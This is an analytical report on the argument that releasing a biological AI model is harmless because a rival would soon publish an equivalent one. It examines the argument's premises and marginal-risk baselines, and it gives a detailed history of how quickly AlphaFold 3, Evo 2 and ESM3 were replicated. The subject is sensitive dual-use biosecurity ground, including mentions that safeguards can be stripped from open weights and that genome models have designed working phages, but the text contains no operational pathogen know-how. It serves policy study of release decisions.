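# The "someone else will release it" argument for publishing biological AI models

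## What the argument claims and which models it is about

Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data such as protein structures, protein sequences or genomes. Genome models, for example, learn from DNA sequences and can score or generate them. Scientists use biological AI models to predict the shapes of proteins, design medicines and judge which mutations cause disease. Biosecurity specialists worry that some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. A research group that trains such a model has to decide how much of it to publish. Developers who favour open publication can argue that a rival university, a startup or a foreign laboratory would soon publish an equivalent model anyway, so withholding theirs would protect nobody.

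A large biological model is expensive to make. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, took several months to train on more than 2,000 graphics processors, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. A group that builds such a model wants other scientists to use and check it, and its funder may require that. The group could put every file online, run the model on its own computers and answer queries, or give it only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, which biosecurity specialists call managed access. But if it believes that a competitor is six months behind and intends to publish everything, restricting access may seem to give up the benefits of openness without keeping a similar model from the public for long.

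### The models and their parts

Structure predictors, of which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best known, take a protein's sequence and return its three-dimensional shape, or the shape of a complex of several molecules. With protein design models, the user specifies a shape or a target, and the model proposes a protein that should fit it. Protein language models, such as ESM-2, learn the patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns the patterns in sentences. Genome models work on DNA itself. Evo 2 can read up to a million nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at once, and researchers have used it to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026) reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested worked in the laboratory. Narrower models predict a single property of a pathogen, such as how easily it spreads or which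 drugs it resists.

Many of these models have one purpose, which their developers know before training starts. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with general-purpose AI, whose dangerous abilities tend to emerge unplanned. So a developer can often foresee what harm a biological model might help with. Two models of the same type and size can therefore also differ a good deal in what help they would give someone with bad intentions.

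A trained model comes as a set of files, and a developer can publish some without the others. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Inference code runs the model, and training code produces the weights from the training data. A group that has the code and the data but no weights must repeat the training and pay for the computing. Having the weights lets a group start work at once and also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning is common and useful. Of the 1,196 biological models that the research group Epoch AI catalogued in 2026, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2.

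An open-weight release puts the weights online for anyone to download, and nobody can undo it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, add a filter, or switch it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users with their own copies can modify them, run them privately and pass them on without the developer's knowledge. Hanke and colleagues call models released this way "irrevocably distributed". By March 2026 the Arc Institute had counted more than 88,000 downloads of Evo 2 from GitHub and more than 100,000 from Hugging Face, the two main sites for sharing code and models. Many of those will be repeat or automated downloads, but deleting the originals now would achieve very little. Researchers have also found that people who have a model's weights can often remove its built-in safeguards.

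Hanke and colleagues note that if the code and the sensitive data are public, someone could retrain a model whose weights are private, perhaps with the help of AI agents.

### Who builds these models, and how openly

The best count of the field comes from the same Epoch AI database, which covers models released since September 2024. Its compilers used language models to filter roughly 34,000 search results and extract the details, and they checked 72 "notable" models and every entry that reported a safeguard by hand. The database includes the leading general-purpose language models as well as specialised biological ones, so its safety figures cover both.

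| What the developers published or documented | Share of 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Code to run the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Training code | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% |
| A risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

Universities produce most of the models, followed by research institutes and companies, and more than half of the models come from the United States and China. These rankings are approximate because Epoch AI could link only about 72% of the models to an organisation and knows little about what drug companies build for themselves. The order is different among the notable models, where companies are far more prominent.

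With hundreds of university groups in the field, it may well be true that somebody is always about to publish a small model. Where developers reported the computing used in training, it ranged from about one day on a single processor to runs costing millions of dollars. Far fewer groups can afford the most expensive runs, so a very large genome model has far fewer plausible rivals than the size of the database suggests. However, Epoch AI judges that the amount and quality of data hold progress back more than computing does.

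Frontier language models make up more than half of the models with safeguards, and only 1.4% of the other models have any. They also account for 60% of the documented risk assessments, which leaves about a dozen for all the specialised biological models. Where a specialised model does have a safeguard, its developers have usually adjusted the model after training or, as with Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, left hazardous sequences out of the training data. The low percentages show that developers rarely consider misuse before publishing. This does not in itself prove carelessness, because most biological models pose no substantial risk, as Hanke and colleagues accept.

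Developers of biological AI models release them openly mostly out of habit and because of cost. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with more than 20 specialists, lists the reasons for open access as encouraging use of a tool, sharing results, allowing peer review, making findings reproducible and keeping the tool available after a grant runs out. Funders and publishers often require open sharing for the same reasons. The list doesn't include what a rival might publish. Cost is another reason to release a model openly. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) notes that an academic group offering its model through a web service has to pay for the servers and maintain the software, usually with no extra funding or staff.

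### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what exists, or would exist, without it. As a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the group releases the model − expected harm if it does not

Most of the disagreement is about the second term, the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) bases it on "existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies". Developers of general-purpose AI use different baselines, and some compare a model with human performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this inconsistency as a problem in its own right.

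When the baseline is existing alternatives, the claim is that similar models are already public, so releasing one more changes little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning and holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Anyone can check such a claim by running the new model and the old ones on the same tests, although most evaluations still do not do this systematically, according to the same paper.

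The "someone else will release it" argument relies on a forecast rather than on existing alternatives. The developer concedes that nothing like the new model is public today but claims that something like it soon will be. Tests of existing models cannot settle that claim, because it concerns a model that does not yet exist and whose maker may not have decided what to do with it.

Both versions are weakened by a moving baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the danger that if each release can be slightly riskier than the last, many small increases can add up to an unacceptable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" for developers to judge each open-weight release against their own previous one. Using a forecast as the baseline loosens the constraint further, because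 the developer does not have to wait for the earlier release to happen.

### The argument in five premises

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Another group will soon publish a similar model (the arrival premise). This rules out the case in which the model stays unmatched for years, and keeping it back keeps the capability out of circulation.
2. The rival's model will be as useful for harm as the one withheld (the equivalence premise). This rules out a rival whose model looks comparable but lacks the dangerous ability, perhaps because it learned from different data.
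3. The rival will publish whatever this developer does (the independence premise). This rules out a rival who copies the first release, hurries because of it, or would have held back if others had.
4. Little safety is gained in the time before the rival publishes (the delay premise). This rules out any worthwhile use of the interval by the people who build defences.
5. Releasing only part of the model gains little safety either (the partial-release premise). This rules out a middle course, such as publishing the paper and the code but giving the weights only to checked users.

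Therefore full release adds little risk.

The argument depends heavily on what "soon" and "little" mean. The delay premise is easy to accept if a rival is two months behind, but if the rival is three years behind, a developer has to believe that three years of work on screening, diagnostics and vaccines would have almost no value. The first and fourth premises therefore have to be judged together.

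The delay premise is a claim about defenders as well as attackers. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that a pause before release is worth having only if somebody uses it to fix problems, for instance by updating the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders, or by validating diagnostic tests. On their account, the premise is true only if nobody uses the delay this way, which depends partly on whether the developer gives defenders early access.

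Examining the training data is a practical way to check the first two premises. Hanke and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a model's sensitive data are openly available or exclusive to its developers. If the data are exclusive, another group cannot easily train the same model, and a rival model of similar size may not be equivalent even if it is released as soon as the argument predicts.

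The argument needs its fifth premise because the first four are rarely true without qualification. If they were, withholding the whole model would gain little, and withholding part of it could hardly gain more. But suppose a delay does improve safety somewhat, while greatly hindering the scientists who would have used the model. A partial release might then secure most of that safety while hindering them much less, and a developer who wants to justify full release has to show that it would not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) takes the opposite view to the fifth premise and recommends managed access for those biological models that add to biosecurity risks.

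Even a sound version of the argument supports only a claim about risk. It doesn't establish how large the benefits of release are, or whether doing something harmful first is excusable because someone else would do it anyway.

### The claim that similar models are already public

Developers who do explain their releases tend to point to similar models that already exist. The fullest example is the safety section of the paper *METAGENE-1*, which describes a genome model of the same name. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) trained the model, which has seven billion weights, on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs of DNA and RNA from American wastewater. They built it to help detect new pathogens in sewage, and they published the weights. Part of their justification is that the model follows a line of open genome models, including DNABERT, HyenaDNA and the first Evo, and "matches the largest of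 these existing models" in size.

The comparison is only one of their reasons. They also point out that the model takes in only short stretches of sequence and can't follow complicated instructions as a chatbot can, which makes it much better suited to detection than to design. They conclude that the current version poses "minimal risk", and they commit to testing more capable successors before any open release. They don't say anywhere in the section that someone else would have published such a model.

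The METAGENE-1 paper's backward-looking claim that similar models already exist has a gap, because models of similar size may not have the same abilities. In the paper's own test of telling human pathogens from other material, METAGENE-1 scored 93 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the best of the four open models it was compared with scored 88. Those four did not include the first Evo, the open model nearest to METAGENE-1 in size. METAGENE-1 was also trained on data that no earlier model had used. None of this shows that the release was dangerous, since recognising a pathogen is very different from designing one. But the claim that similar models already exist needs a comparison on the abilities that matter, even when the other models are available to download and test. The forward-looking argument needs the same comparison with a model that nobody can test yet.

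Other developers reason in much the same way. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, published in July 2026, presents two models trained partly on human pathogens and calls their biosecurity risk "substantially lower" than that of generative genome models such as Evo, because they produce numerical summaries for analysis instead of new sequences. The developers of *Protein Set Transformer*, a model of viral genomes, argue without appealing to other models that only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans, and that the model works at too coarse a level to be of much use for harm. For Evo 2, the Arc Institute cites its exclusion of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, and tests in which the model's attempts at pathogenic viral proteins were "effectively random".

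### Who makes the forward-looking argument

No signed version of the forward-looking argument for releasing a biological model has come to light, though one may well exist. The closest is an open letter to the editors of *Nature*, which a group of researchers wrote after the journal published AlphaFold 3 without its code. According to Rivera's summary, they warned that other scientists "may be compelled to waste time and resources" on reproducing the model. That is roughly the arrival premise, but the researchers were objecting to duplicated effort and to peer review without access to the code. They did not claim that release would be safe because copies were coming.

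Developers of biological models who object to controls usually argue that openness does good or little harm, rather than that someone else will release a similar model. Their arguments would apply even if no rival existed. Rivera reports that they regard the risks as minimal and poorly defined, and that several protein designers at a workshop in January 2025 argued that a design on a computer is no hazard until somebody makes it in a laboratory. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a protein-design community's June 2026 summary of an article in *Nature*, includes similar arguments that the tools help defenders more than attackers and that laboratories in poorer places depend on free software.

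A related argument appears among people who favour more oversight. Hanke and colleagues, who want risk reviews before the riskier models are built, concede that slow or inconsistent mandatory review might push development towards countries or institutions with poor oversight and so raise the total risk. They use this to argue for quick, selective reviews, not for publication.

The reasoning comes closer to formal policy in general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company cite "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" when it justifies a deployment, and marks the framework down for this. The wording doesn't specify whether competitors' future systems count as well as their present ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers that question and finds no settled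 answer, but warns that if companies did count the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. This directly challenges the independence premise, since a rival's decision would then depend on what it expected this developer to do.

General-purpose AI also provides a rough figure for the arrival premise. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a 2024 paper, other groups often reproduce or improve on popular models within one to two years of their first release. This estimate measures how fast others follow a model they have already seen, not how long they would take if nobody had released one first. It also does not cover biological models.

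## How quickly AlphaFold was replicated

AlphaFold offers the best evidence on the arrival and equivalence premises because outside groups have publicly replicated two successive versions and dated each release. The useful measure is replication time, which runs from a model's announcement to another group's public release of an equivalent.

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, after the model had won CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind outlined the method at the time and published the full paper and code in July 2021. By then, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had combined that outline with its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The two papers came out on the same day, about seven months after the announcement. DeepMind's release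 let anyone run AlphaFold 2 but left out the code and data needed to train a new version. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University supplied both in June 2022, about nineteen months after the announcement, with OpenFold, which the group trained from scratch and which matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, while AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. More groups tried to replicate AlphaFold 3, and the first of them succeeded in less time. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences in the table are standard licences that let anyone, including companies, use and alter the files.

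| Model | Public release (time after the original's announcement) | Built by | What they released, and on what terms | Accuracy against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of AlphaFold 2** | | | | |
| RoseTTAFold | July 2021 (7 months) | University of Washington | Code; weights for non-commercial use | Lower |
| OpenFold | June 2022 (19 months) | Columbia University and partners | Training code, weights and data, open to companies | Equal |
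| **Copies of AlphaFold 3** | | | | |
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 (under 4 months) | Baidu | Code to run it and weights, non-commercial | Comparable on the common types of molecule |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 (4 months) | Chai Discovery, a startup | Code to run it and weights; non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 | 77% against 76% on a test with small molecules |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 (6 months) | MIT | Training code, weights and data, MIT licence | Comparable, slightly behind on average |
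| Protenix | January 2025 (8 months) | ByteDance | Code, weights and data pipeline, now Apache 2.0 | Did not yet use two of AlphaFold 3's kinds of input |
| OpenFold3 preview | October 2025 (17 months) | Columbia University and partners | Code and weights, Apache 2.0 | Equal on single RNA molecules, short of parity overall |
| Protenix-v1 | February 2026 (21 months) | ByteDance | Code and weights, Apache 2.0 | Higher on several benchmarks |
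| OpenFold3 preview 2 | March 2026 (22 months) | Columbia University and partners | As before, plus the training data | Close, but behind on antibodies |

Most of these scores come from the developers' own tests on different sets of structures, so comparisons between rows mean little. The release dates are more reliable. Baidu and Chai Discovery took about four months to release their models, and did so before DeepMind had published any AlphaFold 3 code. That is well under the one to two years suggested for popular general-purpose models.

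### The dispute over access to AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, a drug developer, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer has to turn into working software, but not the code or the weights. Outside researchers could use the model only through a website, AlphaFold Server, and only for non-commercial work. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, the site accepted ten requests a day at first and later twenty. Users could choose small molecules only from a fixed list.

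Within a week, ten structural and computational biologists had written the open letter to *Nature* that Rivera summarises. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that nobody could check the paper's claims or use the model on a large scale. They predicted that turning the pseudocode into software that performed nearly as well as the original would take "months of effort". One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

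*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal considers many factors when authors want to withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. In a later editorial, the journal's editors instead argued that private companies fund most research and publish little of it, so journals should work with them to get more of it peer reviewed. AlQuraishi told GEN that this amounted to a double standard, since the journal expects academics to share their code.

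DeepMind soon gave way. By 16 May, after more than 500 scientists had signed a protest letter, members of the AlphaFold 3 team announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs (2024) dates the release to 11 November. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial use, but people who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, as Goddard (2024) told users of a molecular graphics program in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists who qualifies: universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalistic and government bodies. DeepMind kept the training code private. Two years later the terms had barely changed. The weights are still available only from DeepMind,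 and *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how consistently the model runs on different hardware, had to publish its AlphaFold 3 predictions under DeepMind's non-commercial terms.

### Commercial and safety reasons for withholding it

DeepMind said that offering only a website struck the right balance between allowing access for research and protecting its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to look for drugs and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The website's restrictions suit the commercial motive well, because a competing drug company would want to test its own new molecules, and the website allowed neither commercial work nor new molecules. The same restrictions would do little to stop somebody who wanted to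 study the proteins of a pathogen.

DeepMind had concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk beyond that of the structure predictors already available. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) give the reasons in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published on the day of the launch. They report that the company consulted more than 50 experts over the life of the AlphaFold project, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security, and that its staff compared the model with other AI tools and with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that already holds structures from viruses and other pathogens. They also point out that AlphaFold predicts structures and does not design new proteins. The launch included one safety measure, a trial of screening users' requests, but they present it mainly as practice for more powerful models to come.

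This is the marginal risk argument with existing alternatives as its baseline, and it has the same gap as the METAGENE-1 developers' case. DeepMind was advertising a large jump in ability at the same time. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*, gives the companies' figures: AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software, and 65% of interactions with DNA, against 28%. A large gain in accuracy need not raise risk much, particularly for a tool that only predicts shapes. But Griffin and colleagues report no measurements for their comparison, so readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

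The biosecurity reason for leaving out the code therefore came from the journal. Skipper was describing a general policy and did not claim that it had settled this case, although *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an ASBMB opinion article, took the remarks to suggest that it had. A safety motive would also be hard to reconcile with DeepMind's promise, made about a week after publication, to share the weights, since the only thing that had changed by then was that more scientists were angry.

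Rivals might copy a model withheld for safety more slowly than they copied AlphaFold 3. DeepMind kept the AlphaFold 3 weights back largely to protect a business, which gave companies shut out of the model an obvious reason to want a copy. If DeepMind had withheld the model as dangerous, some of the same groups might have hesitated to rebuild it.

### Why copying was quick

The teams that replicated AlphaFold 3 had a detailed description to work from. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) report that they began by reproducing the model from the AlphaFold 3 paper's supplementary material, then tested changes on smaller versions. They kept the changes that helped, including a different order for some of the calculations and a new way of cutting large complexes into pieces for training.

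They also had the same experimental data as DeepMind, because anyone can download the Protein Data Bank. It contains around 200,000 structures that laboratories have determined over some 70 years. The MIT team trained on every structure of adequate quality released before 30 September 2021, which was also DeepMind's cut-off date.

Replicating AlphaFold 3 took more than experimental structures, because DeepMind had also trained it on structures predicted by earlier models, a technique called distillation. Each open release, including DeepMind's own in 2021, had made the next model easier to copy. Wohlwend and colleagues used roughly 270,000 predicted structures that the OpenFold project had made public. For the second OpenFold3 preview, the OpenFold3 Team predicted structures for about 13 million protein sequences using the original OpenFold software and AlphaFold 2's published weights, according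 to its *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*. ByteDance's programmers reused several OpenFold components in Protenix.

The replications also needed relatively little computing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps, processing 256 examples at each. The MIT team trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps of 128 examples, which took about a quarter of the computing time. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1*, the team still needed computing from the US Department of Energy and Genesis Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The OpenFold3 developers trained their second preview on 256 graphics processors, compared with more than 2,000 for Evo 2. Protenix-v1 has 368 million weights, about a twentieth as many as METAGENE-1.

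With all this in place, a small team could do the work. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that Boltz-1 took four months. Two graduate students, Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, led its development, and Wohlwend recalled "a lot of long nights" spent on inconsistencies in the Protein Data Bank. The open letter's prediction of months of effort was therefore about right. Its warning that training costs were putting such models out of reach of universities turned out to be too pessimistic for a model of this size, at least for a university with MIT's connections.

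The last stretch of replication is slower because papers leave out details. Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold consortium's executive committee, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that AlphaFold 3 depends on small technical settings that its creators know but didn't include in the code or the supplement. Teams replicating a model also make their own mistakes. After releasing their first preview, the OpenFold3 developers found several errors in it, including a missing filter for poor-quality template structures and a faulty calculation of the model's confidence in its answers.

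Isomorphic Labs has since made copying harder by publishing less. In February 2026 it announced a drug-discovery system called IsoDDE in a 27-page report that describes what the system can do but includes almost nothing about how it works. Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* reports that AlQuraishi considered it an advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4" and added that "we know nothing of the details". Corso thought much of the gain was achievable with public data, and regarded the system as something "to match — but also to pass". Rivals have only a list of results to aim at, so the time they take to match IsoDDE will be a harder test of the arrival premise than AlphaFold 3 was.

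### What counts as an equivalent model

Replication time for AlphaFold 3 ranges from four months to more than two years, depending on what a copy must do to count as equivalent. The groups that built copies wanted different things from them, and each group's claim to have caught up reflects what it wanted.

Benchmark accuracy is the most common test of equivalence. When the MIT team launched Boltz-1, they had compared it only with Chai-1, and they inferred that it matched AlphaFold 3 because Chai-1 did. On structures from the 2022 CASP contest, they reported that Boltz-1 beat Chai-1 by 65% to 40% on one measure of how well a model places small molecules. Their 2025 paper tested all three models directly, on 66 structures from that contest and 541 newer ones. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on average accuracy, probably because DeepMind had used extra training data for DNA and RNA. For proteins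 binding to each other or to small molecules, the differences among the three were within the margin of error, so Boltz-1 no longer had a clear lead over Chai-1. Judgments of the equivalence premise based on launch-day figures may need similar revision.

Structure predictors sometimes return physically impossible arrangements, with atoms overlapping or bonds stretched too far. Boltz-1x, an updated version of Boltz-1, corrects such errors as it runs. In the MIT team's tests, 97% of its predictions passed a set of physical checks, compared with 58% of AlphaFold 3's. The team's next model, *Boltz-2*, came out in June 2025 and also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 was not built to do. Yet *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above both Boltz models at predicting protein structure. The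 two lines of models are not simply equivalent, because they are now better at different things.

By early 2026, two groups that had built copies of AlphaFold 3 disagreed about whether any copy had matched it. According to ByteDance's release notes for Protenix, version 1 outperforms AlphaFold 3 across varied benchmarks with the same training-data cut-off date, model size and computing budget per prediction. A month later, the OpenFold3 developers published tests comparing their own model with Protenix-v1, both Boltz models and Chai-1. They found that no copy had "fully matched AF3's performance on all modalities", meaning all types of molecule. The clearest gap was in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Users can improve such predictions by running a model many times from different random starting points and picking the best result. With up to 1,000 starting points, AlphaFold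 3 improved more than Protenix-v1 or OpenFold3 did.

The OpenFold3 developers compete with ByteDance, but their assessment is easier to believe because they also ranked their own model below AlphaFold 3 and, in places, below Protenix-v1. The two claims may be compatible, since a model can be better on most benchmarks and worse on antibodies. AlphaFold 3's licence makes checking harder because it excludes commercial organisations. Several companies contribute to OpenFold3, and its team relied on an academic collaborator for AlphaFold 3's results.

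Drug companies need a model whose licence allows commercial use. HelixFold3 did not meet that need, because Baidu's terms were as restrictive as DeepMind's, and the downloadable version of Chai-1 was also non-commercial at first. Boltz-1, released six months after AlphaFold 3, was the first fully open model of comparable accuracy that companies could use. Demand from industry helps to explain why developers kept replicating AlphaFold 3 after DeepMind had opened it to academics.

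Scientists who study how these models learn want to be able to retrain them from scratch. A copy of AlphaFold 3 that allows this took six or 22 months to appear, depending on how strictly one reads the requirement. The MIT team released training code and data with Boltz-1 in November 2024. The OpenFold3 developers nonetheless describe their second preview, released in March 2026, as the only copy that others can train from scratch and that also comes near AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The first preview came without its training data, which the OpenFold Consortium published with the second, including the full set of predicted structures. OpenFold aims for a "bitwise reproduction", a far stricter goal than achieving similar scores. In May 2026, two years after AlphaFold 3's release, it still listed full parity as future work.

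For the argument about release, a replication should be judged by its usefulness for harm, which most of these distinctions do not affect. A non-commercial licence will not deter someone planning to misuse a model, and that person does not need the training data once the weights are public. On this view, AlphaFold 3 had been replicated by August or September 2024, when anyone could download a model of similar general accuracy. DeepMind introduced its approval form for the weights two months later, and the form has never applied to the copies.

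Copies can take even longer to match the original on a particular ability. Benchmarks average over hundreds of ordinary structures, but a dangerous use might depend on one narrow skill. If the copies lag on that skill, as they do on antibodies, a developer who assumed a four-month lead would have underestimated it by at least a year and a half.

AlphaFold 3 is also close to the most favourable case for the premise that someone else will release an equivalent model. Thousands of scientists wanted it, its developers had published the method, the experimental data were free, and a university could obtain enough computing power. Protein language models offered a second route, which the research institute Biohub (2026) used for ESMFold2, an open structure predictor for proteins and complexes released in May 2026. A developer whose model shares these features can expect others to release comparable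 models within months, but replication may take longer if the model depends on private data or an unpublished method.

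## Whether genome models and protein design models are replicated as quickly

Genome models and protein design models give biosecurity specialists more reason to worry than AlphaFold does, because they can propose new sequences. Other groups have been slower to replicate them than they were to replicate AlphaFold. Less than two years after Evo 2 came out, an outside team had matched its smaller version on most of the team's own tests. But nobody outside the Arc Institute's partnership appears to have released a genome model as large as the full Evo 2, and the largest ESM3 still has no full open equivalent.

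### Genome models since Evo

The Arc Institute, Stanford University and the company TogetherAI released the first Evo in 2024. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes a model with seven billion weights that reads up to 131,000 letters of DNA at once. Its developers trained it on DNA from bacteria, similar microbes and the viruses that infect them, and published the weights and the training data. Several of the same people then built Evo 2 and posted their paper in February 2025, about a year before *Nature* published it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with seven billion weights, trained on 2.4 trillion letters, and a full version with 40 billion weights, trained on 9.3 trillion.

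| Model | Released | Built by | Weights | Longest input (letters of DNA) | Learned mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | 2024 | Arc Institute, Stanford, TogetherAI | 7 billion | 131,000 | Microbes and their viruses |
| GENERator | February 2025 | Alibaba Cloud | Up to 3 billion | 98,000 | Eukaryotes |
| Evo 2 | February 2025 | Arc Institute and partners | 7 and 40 billion | 1 million | All domains of life |
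| Genos | October 2025 | BGI-Research and Zhejiang Lab | 1.2 and 10 billion | 1 million | Humans |
| Carbon | By November 2026 | Hugging Face and partners in Beijing and Naples | 0.5, 3 and 8 billion | 786,000 | Eukaryotes |

Outside groups took more than a year to match the first Evo in both size and input length. METAGENE-1 has as many weights as Evo but reads only short sequences. *GENERator* (2025) describes a model that reads nearly as much DNA as Evo but has fewer than half as many weights. Genos, which the Chinese genomics company BGI announced with a research institute in Hangzhou, exceeded Evo in both, according to BGI's *Genos* (2025) and the notes published with its weights, *Genos-10B*. Few groups have built models on this scale. Of the 40 genome models compared in *GENEB* (2026), only Evo and METAGENE-1 have more than four billion weights, though the comparison leaves out the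 larger versions of Evo 2 and Genos.

Genos also matched Evo 2's million-letter input within eight months. But it has a quarter as many weights as the full version of Evo 2, and its developers trained it on human genomes, so its training data left out most of the organisms in Evo 2's. They later added some non-human genomes in a second version. Matching input length is also weak evidence that two models are equivalent. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a model that also reads a million letters, but it predicts how strongly genes are switched on in different cell types and does not write DNA.

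Carbon is the closest match to Evo 2 on test scores. Hugging Face's *The fastest open-source foundation model for DNA* reports that the largest Carbon model scored higher than the seven-billion-weight Evo 2 on five of eight tests, including one on mutations in the cancer gene BRCA2. Evo 2 was clearly ahead on a difficult set of disease-causing mutations outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and the other two tests were nearly tied. Carbon appeared no later than November 2026, when its developers released a successor, so the replication time for the smaller Evo 2 was at most 21 months.

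The developers ran these tests themselves, and at least one test shows how much the choice of test matters. To measure how well a model uses a long input, testers hide a short sequence in a long one and ask the model to retrieve it. Brixi and colleagues hid 100 letters in a million letters of random DNA and reported that Evo 2 could recall them. Hugging Face hid 24 letters in 786,000 letters of real genomes, and the smaller Evo 2 succeeded 53% of the time and Carbon 65%. Hugging Face's *Carbon-3B* reports that in some of the shorter versions of this test, the team ran Evo 2 on only 100 to 150 examples because Evo 2 was slow, compared with 500 for its own model.

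None of the eight tests involves making anything in a laboratory, so they can't show whether Carbon could design working bacteriophages as Evo 2 did. Only a modest share of Carbon's training data was bacterial DNA. A developer who cared about that ability would have no evidence of an equivalent model.

There is even less evidence about the full Evo 2. Hugging Face compared the full version's speed with Carbon's, but ran the eight accuracy tests only against the smaller version. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) reports that Gengram, a ten-billion-weight model, scored higher than the full version on one narrow task, telling primate DNA from that of other mammals. Brixi and colleagues found that their full version was more sensitive than the smaller one to deletions in certain RNA genes, so a model that matches the smaller version may still miss things the full one detects. In October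 2026, 20 months after Evo 2 appeared, *RAGenome* (2026) still cited it as the latest step up in scale.

Evo 2 went unmatched for 20 months, but a withheld Evo 2 could have been matched in more or less time. The Arc Institute published everything, so anyone who wanted a 40-billion-weight genome model could download one, and few groups had a reason to spend millions of dollars on another. Withholding the model would have given them more reason to build their own, as it did for companies shut out of AlphaFold 3. But the institute also published its training data, which people had downloaded more than 48,000 times by early 2026, by the institute's count. A rival without that data would have had to assemble its own, which would have slowed replication. Nobody can say whether the stronger incentive or the extra work would have had the larger effect.

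### The full-size ESM3

ESM3 is a better test because its developer did withhold the largest version. EvolutionaryScale, then a new company, announced the model in 2024. A user can specify any part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest of all three. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the largest version has 98 billion weights and took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI puts the cost of a training run of that size in the high millions of dollars. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion. In May 2026, users could still access the two larger versions only through the company's own servers (*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, 2026).

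The small version of ESM3 is not a substitute for the large one. EvolutionaryScale tested whether ESM3 could design a protein around a few amino acids that are far apart along the chain but close together in space. Larger versions solved harder problems, and further training increased their advantage over smaller ones.

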